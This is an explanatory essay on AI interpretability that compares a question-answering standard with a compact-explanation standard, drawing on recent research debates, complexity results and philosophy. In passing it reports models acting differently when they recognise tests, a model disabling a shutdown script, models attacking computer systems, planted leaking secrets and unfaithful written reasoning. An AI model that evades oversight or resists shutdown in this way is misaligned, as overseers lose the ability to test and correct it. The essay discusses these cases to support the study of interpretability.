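# Two standards for understanding an AI model: answering any question about it, and holding a compact explanation of it

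## What it would mean to understand an AI model

A neural network is a computer program that nobody wrote line by line. Engineers choose its layout, and a training process then adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the network produces good outputs. Those numbers determine everything the finished network computes, and anyone with a copy can read them all. Yet for most of what a large AI model does, researchers cannot explain why it does it or predict what it would do in a situation nobody has tried. Interpretability is the field that works on this problem, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for answers in the network's internal computations.

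Researchers have never agreed on what it would mean to understand an AI model. Some would call a model understood once they could get a correct answer to any question about it. Others want a short account of how the model works, from which its behaviour follows. These two standards call for different tools and support different conclusions about safety.

### Inside a network

Suppose a network that sorts photographs consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which holds one number at a time. One neuron takes its input from two earlier ones. The first has a high value when a wheel is in view, and the second when a windscreen is. For a photograph of a parked car, the wheel neuron holds 0.8 and the windscreen neuron holds 0.5. The later neuron multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results to get 2.1. For a photograph of a lake, both inputs are 0, so the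 later neuron also holds 0.

The multipliers 2 and 1 are weights. Training set them, and they stay the same for every photograph. The numbers 0.8, 0.5 and 2.1 are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name, here the front of a car. The three neurons and the two weights that join them form a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. A language model also has weights, activations, features and circuits, but it works on pieces of text and has billions of weights or more.

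Real networks have rarely looked this tidy. The most famous counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. You can't tell from an activation of 2.1 on such a neuron which of the two is in the picture. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. If that is right, individual neurons are the wrong thing to study.

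Sparse autoencoders were the field's main response. Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, devised them for this purpose in 2023, as agarriga tells it in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

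Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, each *f* is the strength of that pattern on the current input, and the dictionary usually has many more entries than *x* has numbers. Training reduces the error of the sum while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. Ideally, one entry then represents cat faces and another represents car fronts. Anthropic amplified the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude and briefly released the resulting chatbot, whose answers kept returning to the bridge.

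The sum is only approximate, though, and somebody still has to work out what each entry stands for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools like these "don't speak for themselves" and introduces a newer method that turns activations into ordinary sentences.

Whether neurons needed untangling at all is in dispute again. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire who helped develop the early picture, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its classic evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). He also reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none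 to at least 99%.

Some independent evidence supports this for language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a small Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

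### Why having the weights is not enough

Someone with all of a model's weights can compute its exact output for any input by running it, which is more than any biologist can do with a brain. But each run shows only the output for one input, not why the model produced it or what the model would do with inputs nobody has thought to try.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) revisits an early statement of the field's purpose, which compared understanding a model to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. A computer can run the compiled program perfectly, though the computer's owner may have no idea what is in it. The statement also noted that the creators of large models keep discovering new capabilities in them, including harmful ones, years after training.

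Readable neurons would help with this, but they would not be enough either. Even with a correct label on each of several million neurons, a reader would still have to work out how they act together, and Cammarata concedes that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

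That figure is best taken as a way of expressing how little is known. Nobody has measured it, and it is not obvious what to measure. It could be the share of neurons with a correct label, the share of questions about the model that someone can answer, or the share of its behaviour that someone can derive from a theory. These measures could give very different figures for the same model.

### Two standards

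A mechanic might know one engine so well that she can answer any question about it, including why it stalled on Tuesday, at what temperature a certain seal will fail, and what would happen on a different fuel. She might still be unable to write a one-page explanation of how the engine works. The explanation would be that fuel burns in a cylinder, the hot gas drives a piston, a crankshaft turns the piston's stroke into rotation, and valves let the exhaust out in time for the next charge. A reader could work out from this page what a dead spark plug or a blocked exhaust would do, but not the temperature at which the seal will fail.

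The question-answering standard corresponds to the mechanic. By this standard, we understand a model when a tool or a person can correctly answer any question about it with an acceptable amount of effort. It does not matter how they reach the answers or whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

By the compact-explanation standard, someone understands a model when they can derive its behaviour from an explanation much shorter than the model itself. Even a perfect copy of the weights does not meet this standard, because it is as long as the model.

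### The dispute of December 2025

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the choice between these aims public on 1 December 2025. In it, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team was changing direction. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now wanted to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and to measure progress by "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests on present models that stand in for the problems of future ones. In one such task, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model, and a second group, who do not know the goal, tries to find it.

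They gave several reasons. Complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders left an error that showed no sign of going away. When an experimenter disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes it harder to infer what the disabled part did. Modern systems also work through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, which adds complexity that a circuit diagram of a single step would not capture.

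The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose tests for misaligned behaviour had returned a rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did not need a full account of the model to do this. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also assessed sparse autoencoders, which the team had worked on for most of 2024. Nanda said they are good at finding things a researcher did not expect, but do worse than much simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

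Within days, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI speaking only for himself, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants to understand fully how neural networks work, because this makes faults easier to diagnose and is more likely to carry over to future models. He admits that "full understanding" has no precise definition, but thinks progress towards it is measurable. One test is to replace the activation of everything outside a proposed circuit with its average and check whether the behaviour remains.

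By that kind of test, circuits have become much simpler. In 2022 the best-known circuit in a language model, which handles one small grammatical task, included more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's group explains behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because his group trained new models to have simple circuits instead of analysing an existing one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the programme "a very ambitious bet" and says it has a long way to go before it reaches the most powerful models.

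On 18 December, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce, proposed a third approach, which is to train AI assistants to interpret other models. The training task should be one that an assistant can't do well without learning something about the other model's internals, such as predicting what happens when an experimenter changes them. People then ask the assistant questions about the model. In his group's prototype, one part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part answers questions using only that list. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, are a related method.

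Steinhardt's proposal relies most clearly on the question-answering standard. Any complete understanding is in the assistant, and people get it one answer at a time. The list of concepts is short, but it describes one input, not the whole model. Gao leans towards compact explanation, since he counts it as a success when a person can fully understand some of his circuits with a day's work. Nanda's team is closer to the question-answering standard, though it wants answers to a chosen set of important questions and has given up on answering every question. Some of its tasks aren't questions, such as repairing a test by subtracting a pattern of activations.

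The distinction between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" work is therefore different from the distinction between the two standards. A diagram that correctly labelled every part of a large model would be a major success for ambitious work, but it could still be far too long to count as a compact explanation. Pragmatic work sometimes produces very compact explanations, such as a one-sentence account of a single behaviour that doesn't mention circuits. For example, Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that the behaviour came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

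A commenter under Gao's post confused the labels further by suggesting that full understanding might mean that a person can answer arbitrary questions about the system without handing them to another system. This is the question-answering standard with a human in place of the tool. The commenter thought it unattainable because a person cannot hold all the detail in a large model, and because even one perfect answer requires assurance that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong.

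### A year later

Nanda has not changed his view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he said in October 2026 that Cammarata's work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture, and he objected that it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Neither Gao nor Steinhardt appears to have announced a change of view.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a full understanding of mechanisms, but its priorities have shifted. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Another is a run of incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems, and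 investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In both cases, researchers need answers to questions about a model. Nanda and his colleagues had already praised Lindsey's group a year earlier as a good example of pragmatic work, and the team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

### What depends on the choice

People responsible for AI models need to know different things about them. An overseer watching a model at work, for example, may have only a few seconds to decide whether to let an action through. A quick, correct answer about that action may be all the overseer needs, and a theory of the whole model might be no use in that time.

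An auditor examining a model before release often does not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A tool that correctly answers any question is of limited help to an auditor who has not thought of the right one. The auditor also has to explain any problem they find. Nanda gives the example of a model that plants a security hole in important monitoring code. The model may have been confused or may have done it deliberately, and he does not expect anyone to respond properly until investigators can make a rigorous case for either explanation.

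Safety arguments have the hardest demand to meet. A developer who argues that a model will not deceive its users is making a claim about situations that have not arisen yet, and has to give outsiders reason to believe it. Nanda describes an old hope of reverse-engineering the whole model to establish with certainty that it contains no deception. Without that, correct answers about a million past conversations would not settle the claim. Someone would also have to answer a question that covers every conversation the model might have, and show why that answer deserves trust.

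## The first standard: correct answers on demand

If the question-answering standard required a perfect and instant answer to every conceivable question, nothing would ever meet it. A usable version has to settle which questions count, how often the answers must be right, what an answer may cost, and whether a person or a tool holds the knowledge. With those four parameters, the definition becomes:

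> A holder *H* understands a model *M*, relative to a set of questions *Q*, an accuracy *a* and a budget *B*, if *H* answers a question drawn from *Q* correctly with probability at least *a* and uses no more than *B* to answer it.

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank whose model accepts or rejects loan applications based on seven yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has a stable job, is over 40, has had a loan before, owns a house, has children, is married and has a criminal record. The bank's lawyers may only want to know whether marriage affects the decisions, while its engineers want to know what each neuron does. A tool could satisfy the lawyers and be useless to the engineers, so "understood" means little until someone specifies the questions in *Q*. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*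 (2025), for example, the questions are about what information a model represents internally and how that information affects its output.

High accuracy can be worthless when the behaviour in question is rare. Suppose a chatbot reveals a password in one conversation out of 10,000. A tool that always answers "no" when asked whether a conversation contains a leak is right 99.99% of the time but never finds a leak. For safety, it therefore matters who chooses the questions, because a tool that is accurate on typical questions can be far less accurate on questions an auditor picks to expose its errors.

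The budget keeps the standard from being trivial. Without it, anyone with the weights and a computer would already completely understand what the model decides, because they could run it on every possible input. Seven yes-or-no facts allow only 2⁷ = 128 different applicants, so the bank could list the model's decision for each one and use the list to answer any question about its decisions. With 300 facts, the list would have about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

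*H* can be a person or a tool, and is judged only by its answers. An oracle like the one the physicist David Deutsch imagined, which predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing, could meet the standard for many choices of *Q*.

### Five kinds of question

The bank might ask very different things about its model:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| What the model will do | Will it accept this applicant? |
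| Why it did this and not that | Why did it reject her and accept her neighbour? |
| What an internal state represents | Does a high value on this neuron stand for financial security? |
| What would change under an intervention | Would it still reject her if an engineer set that neuron to zero? |
| Whether any input produces a behaviour | Is there anyone it would accept if married and reject if single? |

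What counts as a correct answer is least clear for questions about internal states, because it depends on what it takes for a state to represent something. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses two criteria. One is information, where a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. The other is use, where what a state represents depends on what it goes on to cause. The two criteria can give different answers, but they agree in one experiment that Chalmers describes. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found activations that tracked the colour of the piece on a particular square. When they changed those activations from "black" to "white", the network's moves changed to suit a white piece.

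Identifying which concepts are active in a system may not be enough either. Chalmers points out that a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters whether the system has the instruction as a goal or only as a belief about what someone else wants. Activation oracles and similar tools are meant to answer such questions in plain language.

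### Questions about every input

The standard becomes far more demanding once *Q* includes universal questions. Local answers can establish that no input produces a behaviour only if they cover every input.

A tool that answered universal questions would also be a powerful search engine. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text it works on, and reads prompts of exactly ten tokens. Suppose also that one of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts makes the model reveal a password. Someone who could only ask about one prompt at a time would almost certainly never find it. With universal questions, an auditor could ask whether any prompt in the first half of an ordered list reveals the password, keep the half that contains the prompt, and repeat. This would find the prompt in fewer than 160 questions.

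In practice, auditors take samples. To measure how much sampling can miss, Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 combinations of a secret and a model, at least one prompt produced a leak. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those combinations. Such a sample covers only a sixteenth of the set, so if a single prompt leaks, the sample misses it 94% of the time. Even with ten leaking prompts, it misses them all about 52% of the time.

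In the same experiments, for one of 48 combinations, the verdict on the full set of prompts depended on whether the researchers ran the prompts one at a time or in batches. An answer about every input therefore has to specify how the model runs, as well as its weights.

### Explaining as answering

The idea that an explanation is an answer to a question has a long history in philosophy. Bas van Fraassen defended it in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account, a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, the alternatives the asker has in mind, and a standard for what sort of reason is relevant. "Why did the model reject this applicant?" might mean why it rejected her but accepted her neighbour, or why it rejected her this year after accepting her last year. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

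Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, give the example of a program that labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. Saying that the animal is blue helps someone who wonders why the program didn't choose a chickadee, but someone who wonders why it didn't choose denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and beak. A tool can therefore give a true reply that fails to answer the question if the question doesn't make clear which alternative the person has in mind.

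James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation must also let people work out what would have happened if things had been different, and in particular what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer signals a coming storm, but forcing the needle up won't stop the storm. An activation that rises whenever a model lies might be like the barometer, in which case suppressing it wouldn't affect the lying. If Woodward is right, a tool that predicts a model's behavior very well but can't answer questions about interventions doesn't explain the model.

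Other philosophers see understanding as an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Alison Hills's view that it requires "cognitive control". Someone might accept, only because a friend said so, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. Hills holds that this person doesn't understand why giving is right unless they can also draw further conclusions from the connection between the two claims. On similar grounds, other philosophers hold that a car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen.

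This is close to the question-answering standard, which also judges understanding by what it enables someone to do. Emily Sullivan objects that the abilities involved are not special, because ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. Knowing that a traffic light is red, she argues, involves being able to notice when it changes. Her objection matters for what understanding is, but it does little to weaken the standard as a test. If knowledge and understanding both produce reliable answers, asking questions is a reasonable way to look for either.

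The ability view makes it harder to say who holds the understanding. If Hills is right that abilities are hard or impossible to pass on just by telling someone, an overseer who reads correct answers off a screen would know many facts about a model without understanding it. Stephen Grimm thinks understanding can sometimes be passed on quite easily. When a friend arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands why at once. But the listener already knows how traffic works. People know much less about the inside of a neural network, so an equally short answer from an interpretability tool may give them only a fact.

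Weld and Bansal proposed an early form of the question-answering standard for AI, in which a model is intelligible to the degree that a human user can predict how a change in a feature will change its output. Since any explanation simple enough to follow leaves something out, they wanted users to be able to ask follow-up questions. In their example, a program classifies a photograph as a fish, and the user suspects that it is relying on the background. The user asks which training pictures influenced the decision, then removes the background and tries again. Users could also change the contrast, or ask for more detail or for the smallest change that would produce a different result.

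### Formal languages for questions

Arenas and colleagues designed a query language for models called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). As with a database query language, a user can write a question without knowing how the computer will answer it. FOIL covers models that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no decision. Besides the usual logical terms "and", "not", "there is" and "for every", it has two basic relations. Pos(*x*) means that *x* is a fully specified input and the model accepts it, and *x* ⊆ *y* means that *y* agrees with everything specified in *x* and may specify more.

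To find out whether the bank's model would ever lend to a married person without children, a user writes:

∃*x* (Pos(*x*) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ *x*)

The symbol ⊥ leaves a feature unspecified, while the 0 specifies "no children" and the 1 specifies "married". A longer formula expresses a test for bias, namely whether any two applicants who differ only in protected features, such as marital status, get opposite decisions.

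With a language like this, *Q* is exactly the set of questions that someone can write in it. A sound procedure derives the answers from the model itself, so they are not just plausible guesses. The group tested its prototype on decision trees, which are models that apply a series of tests to an input, each depending on the result of the last. The prototype handled 60 random queries on trees with up to 1,000 leaves, and none took longer than 2.5 seconds on an ordinary computer.

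FOIL has serious limits, even on decision trees. The 2021 paper identified one natural query that no fast method can answer under standard assumptions. The query is whether a partly described applicant's missing features can be filled in so that the model accepts the person and would still do so after a change in any one feature. In *ExplAIner*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) proved that other fixed FOIL queries are harder still, reaching arbitrarily high levels on the standard scale of difficulty. They also proved that FOIL cannot express a query for the smallest set of features that is enough to settle a decision, one of the most common requests in the field.

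Their replacement language, ExplAIner, lets users compare how many features two descriptions specify, and it restricts how the parts of a query can combine. Any given query then needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a logical formula. This guarantee holds for types of model where a computer can quickly check whether a partial description settles the decision. These include decision trees, but almost certainly not neural networks in general. FOIL also treats the model as a black box, so its users can't ask about activations or circuits.

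### How hard the answers are to find

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem. When a problem is NP-complete, a computer can quickly check a proposed example that would make the answer "yes", but no known method finds such examples fast in every case. When a problem is coNP-complete, a computer can quickly check a counterexample that would make the answer "no", but no known method establishes "yes" fast in every case. Most experts believe neither kind of problem has a fast method, although nobody has proved it.

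Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these categories to compare types of model. They proposed that one type is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is easier to answer for it. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, then compared questions about one decision with the corresponding questions about all of them. The table combines some of their results:

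| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features reverse this decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle this decision, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do these features settle every decision? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* features settle this decision? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
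| Do some *k* features settle every decision? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Most experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because they combine a search through possible sets of features with a difficult check on each set.

Neural networks are worst or tied for worst in every row, which supports the common belief that they are hard to interpret. Whether trees or linear models do better depends on the question. For example, trees do better when someone asks what share of applicants with certain features the model accepts, because that count is hard to compute for linear models.

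A question about a single decision can depend on a claim about every possible input. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author asks why the model rejected her paper, and the journal replies that it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it mattered. That answer is correct only if the model would reject every possible paper with those two properties. For a neural network, checking this is coNP-complete.

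A universal question is sometimes easier than its local counterpart. For trees and neural networks, Bassan and colleagues found that it is easier to identify the smallest set of features that settles every decision than the smallest set that settles one. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, and any of them could be the smallest. Only one minimal set settles every decision, so a program can find it by going through the features in any order and discarding each one if the remaining features still settle every decision. For a neural network, each check is itself a hard problem, but the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of features.

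The best-known result about universal questions comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a naive method may have to consider 2ⁿ combinations for *n* ReLUs. *Reluplex* nevertheless proved several properties of 45 small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. The method delays splitting each ReLU into separate on and off cases for as long as possible, and many ReLUs never need to be split.

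Hardness results of this kind describe the worst case in a class of models, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. However, the aircraft networks were tiny compared with a language model, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, have proved more difficult. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard it is to determine whether any input makes a transformer of a certain kind give a positive result. For transformers as theorists usually define them, no algorithm can settle this in every case, however long it runs. When numbers have limited precision, as on real hardware, algorithms exist, but in some settings none can be fast in every case, even if every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

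Another universal question is whether two models behave identically on every input, which a company might ask after compressing its model. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that, for one simplified type of transformer, answering this question can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the models. It also describes practical verification of transformers as largely out of reach, in contrast to steady progress on simpler networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise mentions only a few works on transformer verification.

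Feng and Stiller studied how hard it is to certify that no prompt up to a set length makes a language model leak a secret. Anyone can check that a given prompt causes a leak by running the model. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. If a widely held conjecture is true, some safe models therefore have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. A tool might correctly report that no prompt makes such a model leak the secret, but have no practical way to prove it. Exact certification is harder still when the model picks its words partly at random and the limit is on the probability of a leak.

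The result depends on the model's design. Feng and Stiller also describe a restricted type of transformer for which certification is fast. Its early layers process only short stretches of text, and only one component, in the last layer, processes the whole prompt. With just two layers that process the whole prompt, certification can be coNP-complete. Today's large language models have many more such layers.

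Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard it is to find circuits inside a network, such as the smallest part that is enough to produce a behaviour. They found that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, even if an approximate answer would do.

### Running the model, reading its reasoning and logging its thoughts

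An engineer can run the model to find out what it will do on one input, and can change an activation during the run to find out what one intervention would do. Neither result shows what the activation represents. Answering universal questions by running the model would require a brute-force search, which the budget rules out.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes little effort, but it may not address the reader's question. Chalmers says such reasoning is often "unfaithful", citing experiments in which models gave false accounts of why they had answered as they did. He also expects it to leave out important parts of the model's internal processing. Under the question-answering standard, a tool may use written reasoning as evidence, but it must still answer correctly when that reasoning is misleading.

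Chalmers proposes a more ambitious method, which he calls thought logging. A separate system would examine an AI system's computations and keep a running list of its goals, judgements and other attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. An extended log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

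A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. For example, a system that believes that it is raining would also believe that it is raining or that the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. He also suggests a search process that returns every attitude matching a criterion, which would amount to a question-answering tool for one part of *Q*. Even a perfect log of a chess program's past games would not show what the program would have done if someone had changed its goal halfway through, or whether there is any position in which it would try to cheat.

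## The second standard: a compact explanation

Someone who knew how a chess program chooses its moves could work out what it would do in games it has never played. The compact-explanation standard requires knowledge of this kind:

> A holder *H* understands a model *M*, over a set of inputs *D*, if *H* has an account that is much shorter than *M*, matches what *M* computes to within a stated error, covers every input in *D*, and lets *H* derive *M*'s behaviour with acceptable effort without running *M*.

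Suppose the bank's loan model accepted exactly those applicants who had a stable job and no criminal record. That one-sentence rule would describe the model's decisions and replace a list of 128 of them. A lawyer could apply it in her head.

Each condition rules out something that would not explain the model. If length did not matter, a copy of the weights would qualify. If accuracy did not matter, "the model always tells the truth" would qualify for any chatbot, since it is short and gives a prediction for every conversation. An account of one conversation can be short and accurate, but it leaves out all the others. A compressed file of the weights may be short, accurate and complete, but nobody can derive anything from it without unpacking it and running the model.

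### Rules and exceptions

The usual measure of an account's length is its description length, the number of bits it takes to state something exactly. A two-part code adds the length of a general rule to the length of whatever the rule leaves out, such as a list of exceptions:

*L*(data) = *L*(rule) + *L*(data given the rule)

The minimum description length principle favours the rule with the smallest total length, counting both the rule and its exceptions. A crude rule is short but needs many exceptions, while a rule that builds in every exception is long.

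A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs, so a table of its answers takes 1,048,576 bits. If the model computes parity, it answers "yes" exactly when an odd number of its inputs are "yes". That rule fits in one line of about 50 characters, which takes about 400 bits at 8 bits per character. Anyone who knows the rule can also deduce, without checking any cases, that changing any single input reverses the answer.

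If the model departs from parity on 100 inputs, each takes 20 bits to identify, and the total rises to about 2,400 bits. With some 52,000 exceptions, or 5% of all inputs, a plain list of them would be as long as the table, though more efficient codes are shorter. Each exception takes the same 20 bits to list, whether it is harmless or is the one input that makes the model reveal a password. An explanation that omits the password input is 20 bits shorter and still right on 99.9999% of inputs. Rare failures are therefore as much of a problem here as for the question-answering standard, and the error allowance in the definition has to account for them.

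Most tables have no short rule. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables for a model of this size. A description that saves more than 10 bits has at most 1,048,565 bits, and fewer than 2^1,048,566 strings are that short. Since each string can describe only one table, fewer than one table in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 has such a description. A different language would not help, because a language that shortens the descriptions of some tables lengthens those of others. Morales Carbonell, in *Compressing Graphs*, makes the same point about mental representations, arguing that any scheme that loses no information must lengthen some of them.

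So a compact explanation need not exist. But neural networks are nothing like randomly chosen tables, so the search for one is not hopeless. A language model's weights are already a far shorter description of its behaviour than a table of every prompt and response would be. Nobody knows how much shorter than the weights an explanation could be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network can handle new inputs only because it has learned regularities in its training data, and that regularities make compression possible. But language models also memorise facts that follow from no rule, such as people's dates of birth. An exact explanation would have to list those facts, so a compact one could at best describe where the model stores them and how it looks them up.

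The parity rule also doesn't specify how the model arrives at its answers. One network might count the "yes" inputs and check whether the total is odd, while another might go through the inputs in order and flip a switch at every "yes". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of changing an activation needs an explanation of the steps. The definition above therefore requires an explanation to match the model's computation as well as its answers.

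### Small models and small files

This standard is easy to confuse with an older idea of transparency. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can step through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. He notes that one could measure this by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for one prediction. The two measures can give different results, since a decision tree can be enormous even though the path from its root to any one leaf is short. By Lipton's reasoning, no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with very many features, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a small neural network.

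Simulatability is a property of a model, while the compact-explanation standard applies to an account of the model. A network might compute parity with a million weights, too many for anyone to step through by hand, yet a one-line description would predict all its answers. Anyone can look up an answer in a table of 32 random entries, but no account of the table is likely to be much shorter than the table itself. A person could also work through every step of a calculation a hundred times and never notice the pattern in the results.

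Engineers often shrink a model's file by storing each weight in fewer bits, which can cut the file to a quarter of its size with little loss of performance, but the smaller file is no easier to reason from. Theorists also use description length to study why networks do well on data they have not seen, but these descriptions too are meant for a computer. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves an upper bound on the description length of a network's weights, but that length is relative to the training algorithm, so the description hardly helps a person know what the network will do.

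### The philosophical case

Philosophers linked explanation to economy long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, derives several separate gas laws from the motion of molecules. Philip Kitcher objected that there is no clear way to count independent facts, since anyone can join two laws with an "and" and call the result one law. In his own account, which he set out most fully in 1989, a science explains well when it derives many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument.

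One objection to both is that some explanations unify nothing. A knocked-over cup explains the stain on a carpet, but this explanation is a single causal claim, not an argument that fits a pattern. Kitcher replied that our causal claims themselves depend on unifying patterns. Paul Humphreys raised a different problem, which Wilkenfeld recounts in *Understanding as Compression*. Logicians can build all of propositional logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". The resulting system is more unified than the usual one with "and", "or" and "not", but it is much harder to understand.

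The mathematician Gregory Chaitin linked comprehension to compression by comparing a scientific theory to a computer program that outputs the observations. On his view, the shorter the program, the better we understand the observations, and if no program is shorter than the data, there is nothing to understand. An obvious objection is that zipping a file compresses it but does not generally help anyone understand its contents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who accept much of Chaitin's view, concede this and reply that only compressions that help someone understand count as explanations. Their reply answers the objection but leaves open the harder question of what makes a compression helpful.

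Chaitin also proved that for any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind, there is a length L such that the axioms cannot prove, of any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L. So if researchers fail to find a compact account of a large network, they may be unable to prove that none exists.

Daniel Wilkenfeld defines understanding by what a person can do with a compact representation. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation, which he calls a kernel. His example is a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof in logic before an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest. A kernel can be very small. For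 example, a few principles of supply and demand are enough to predict what a hurricane on the Gulf Coast will do to oil prices.

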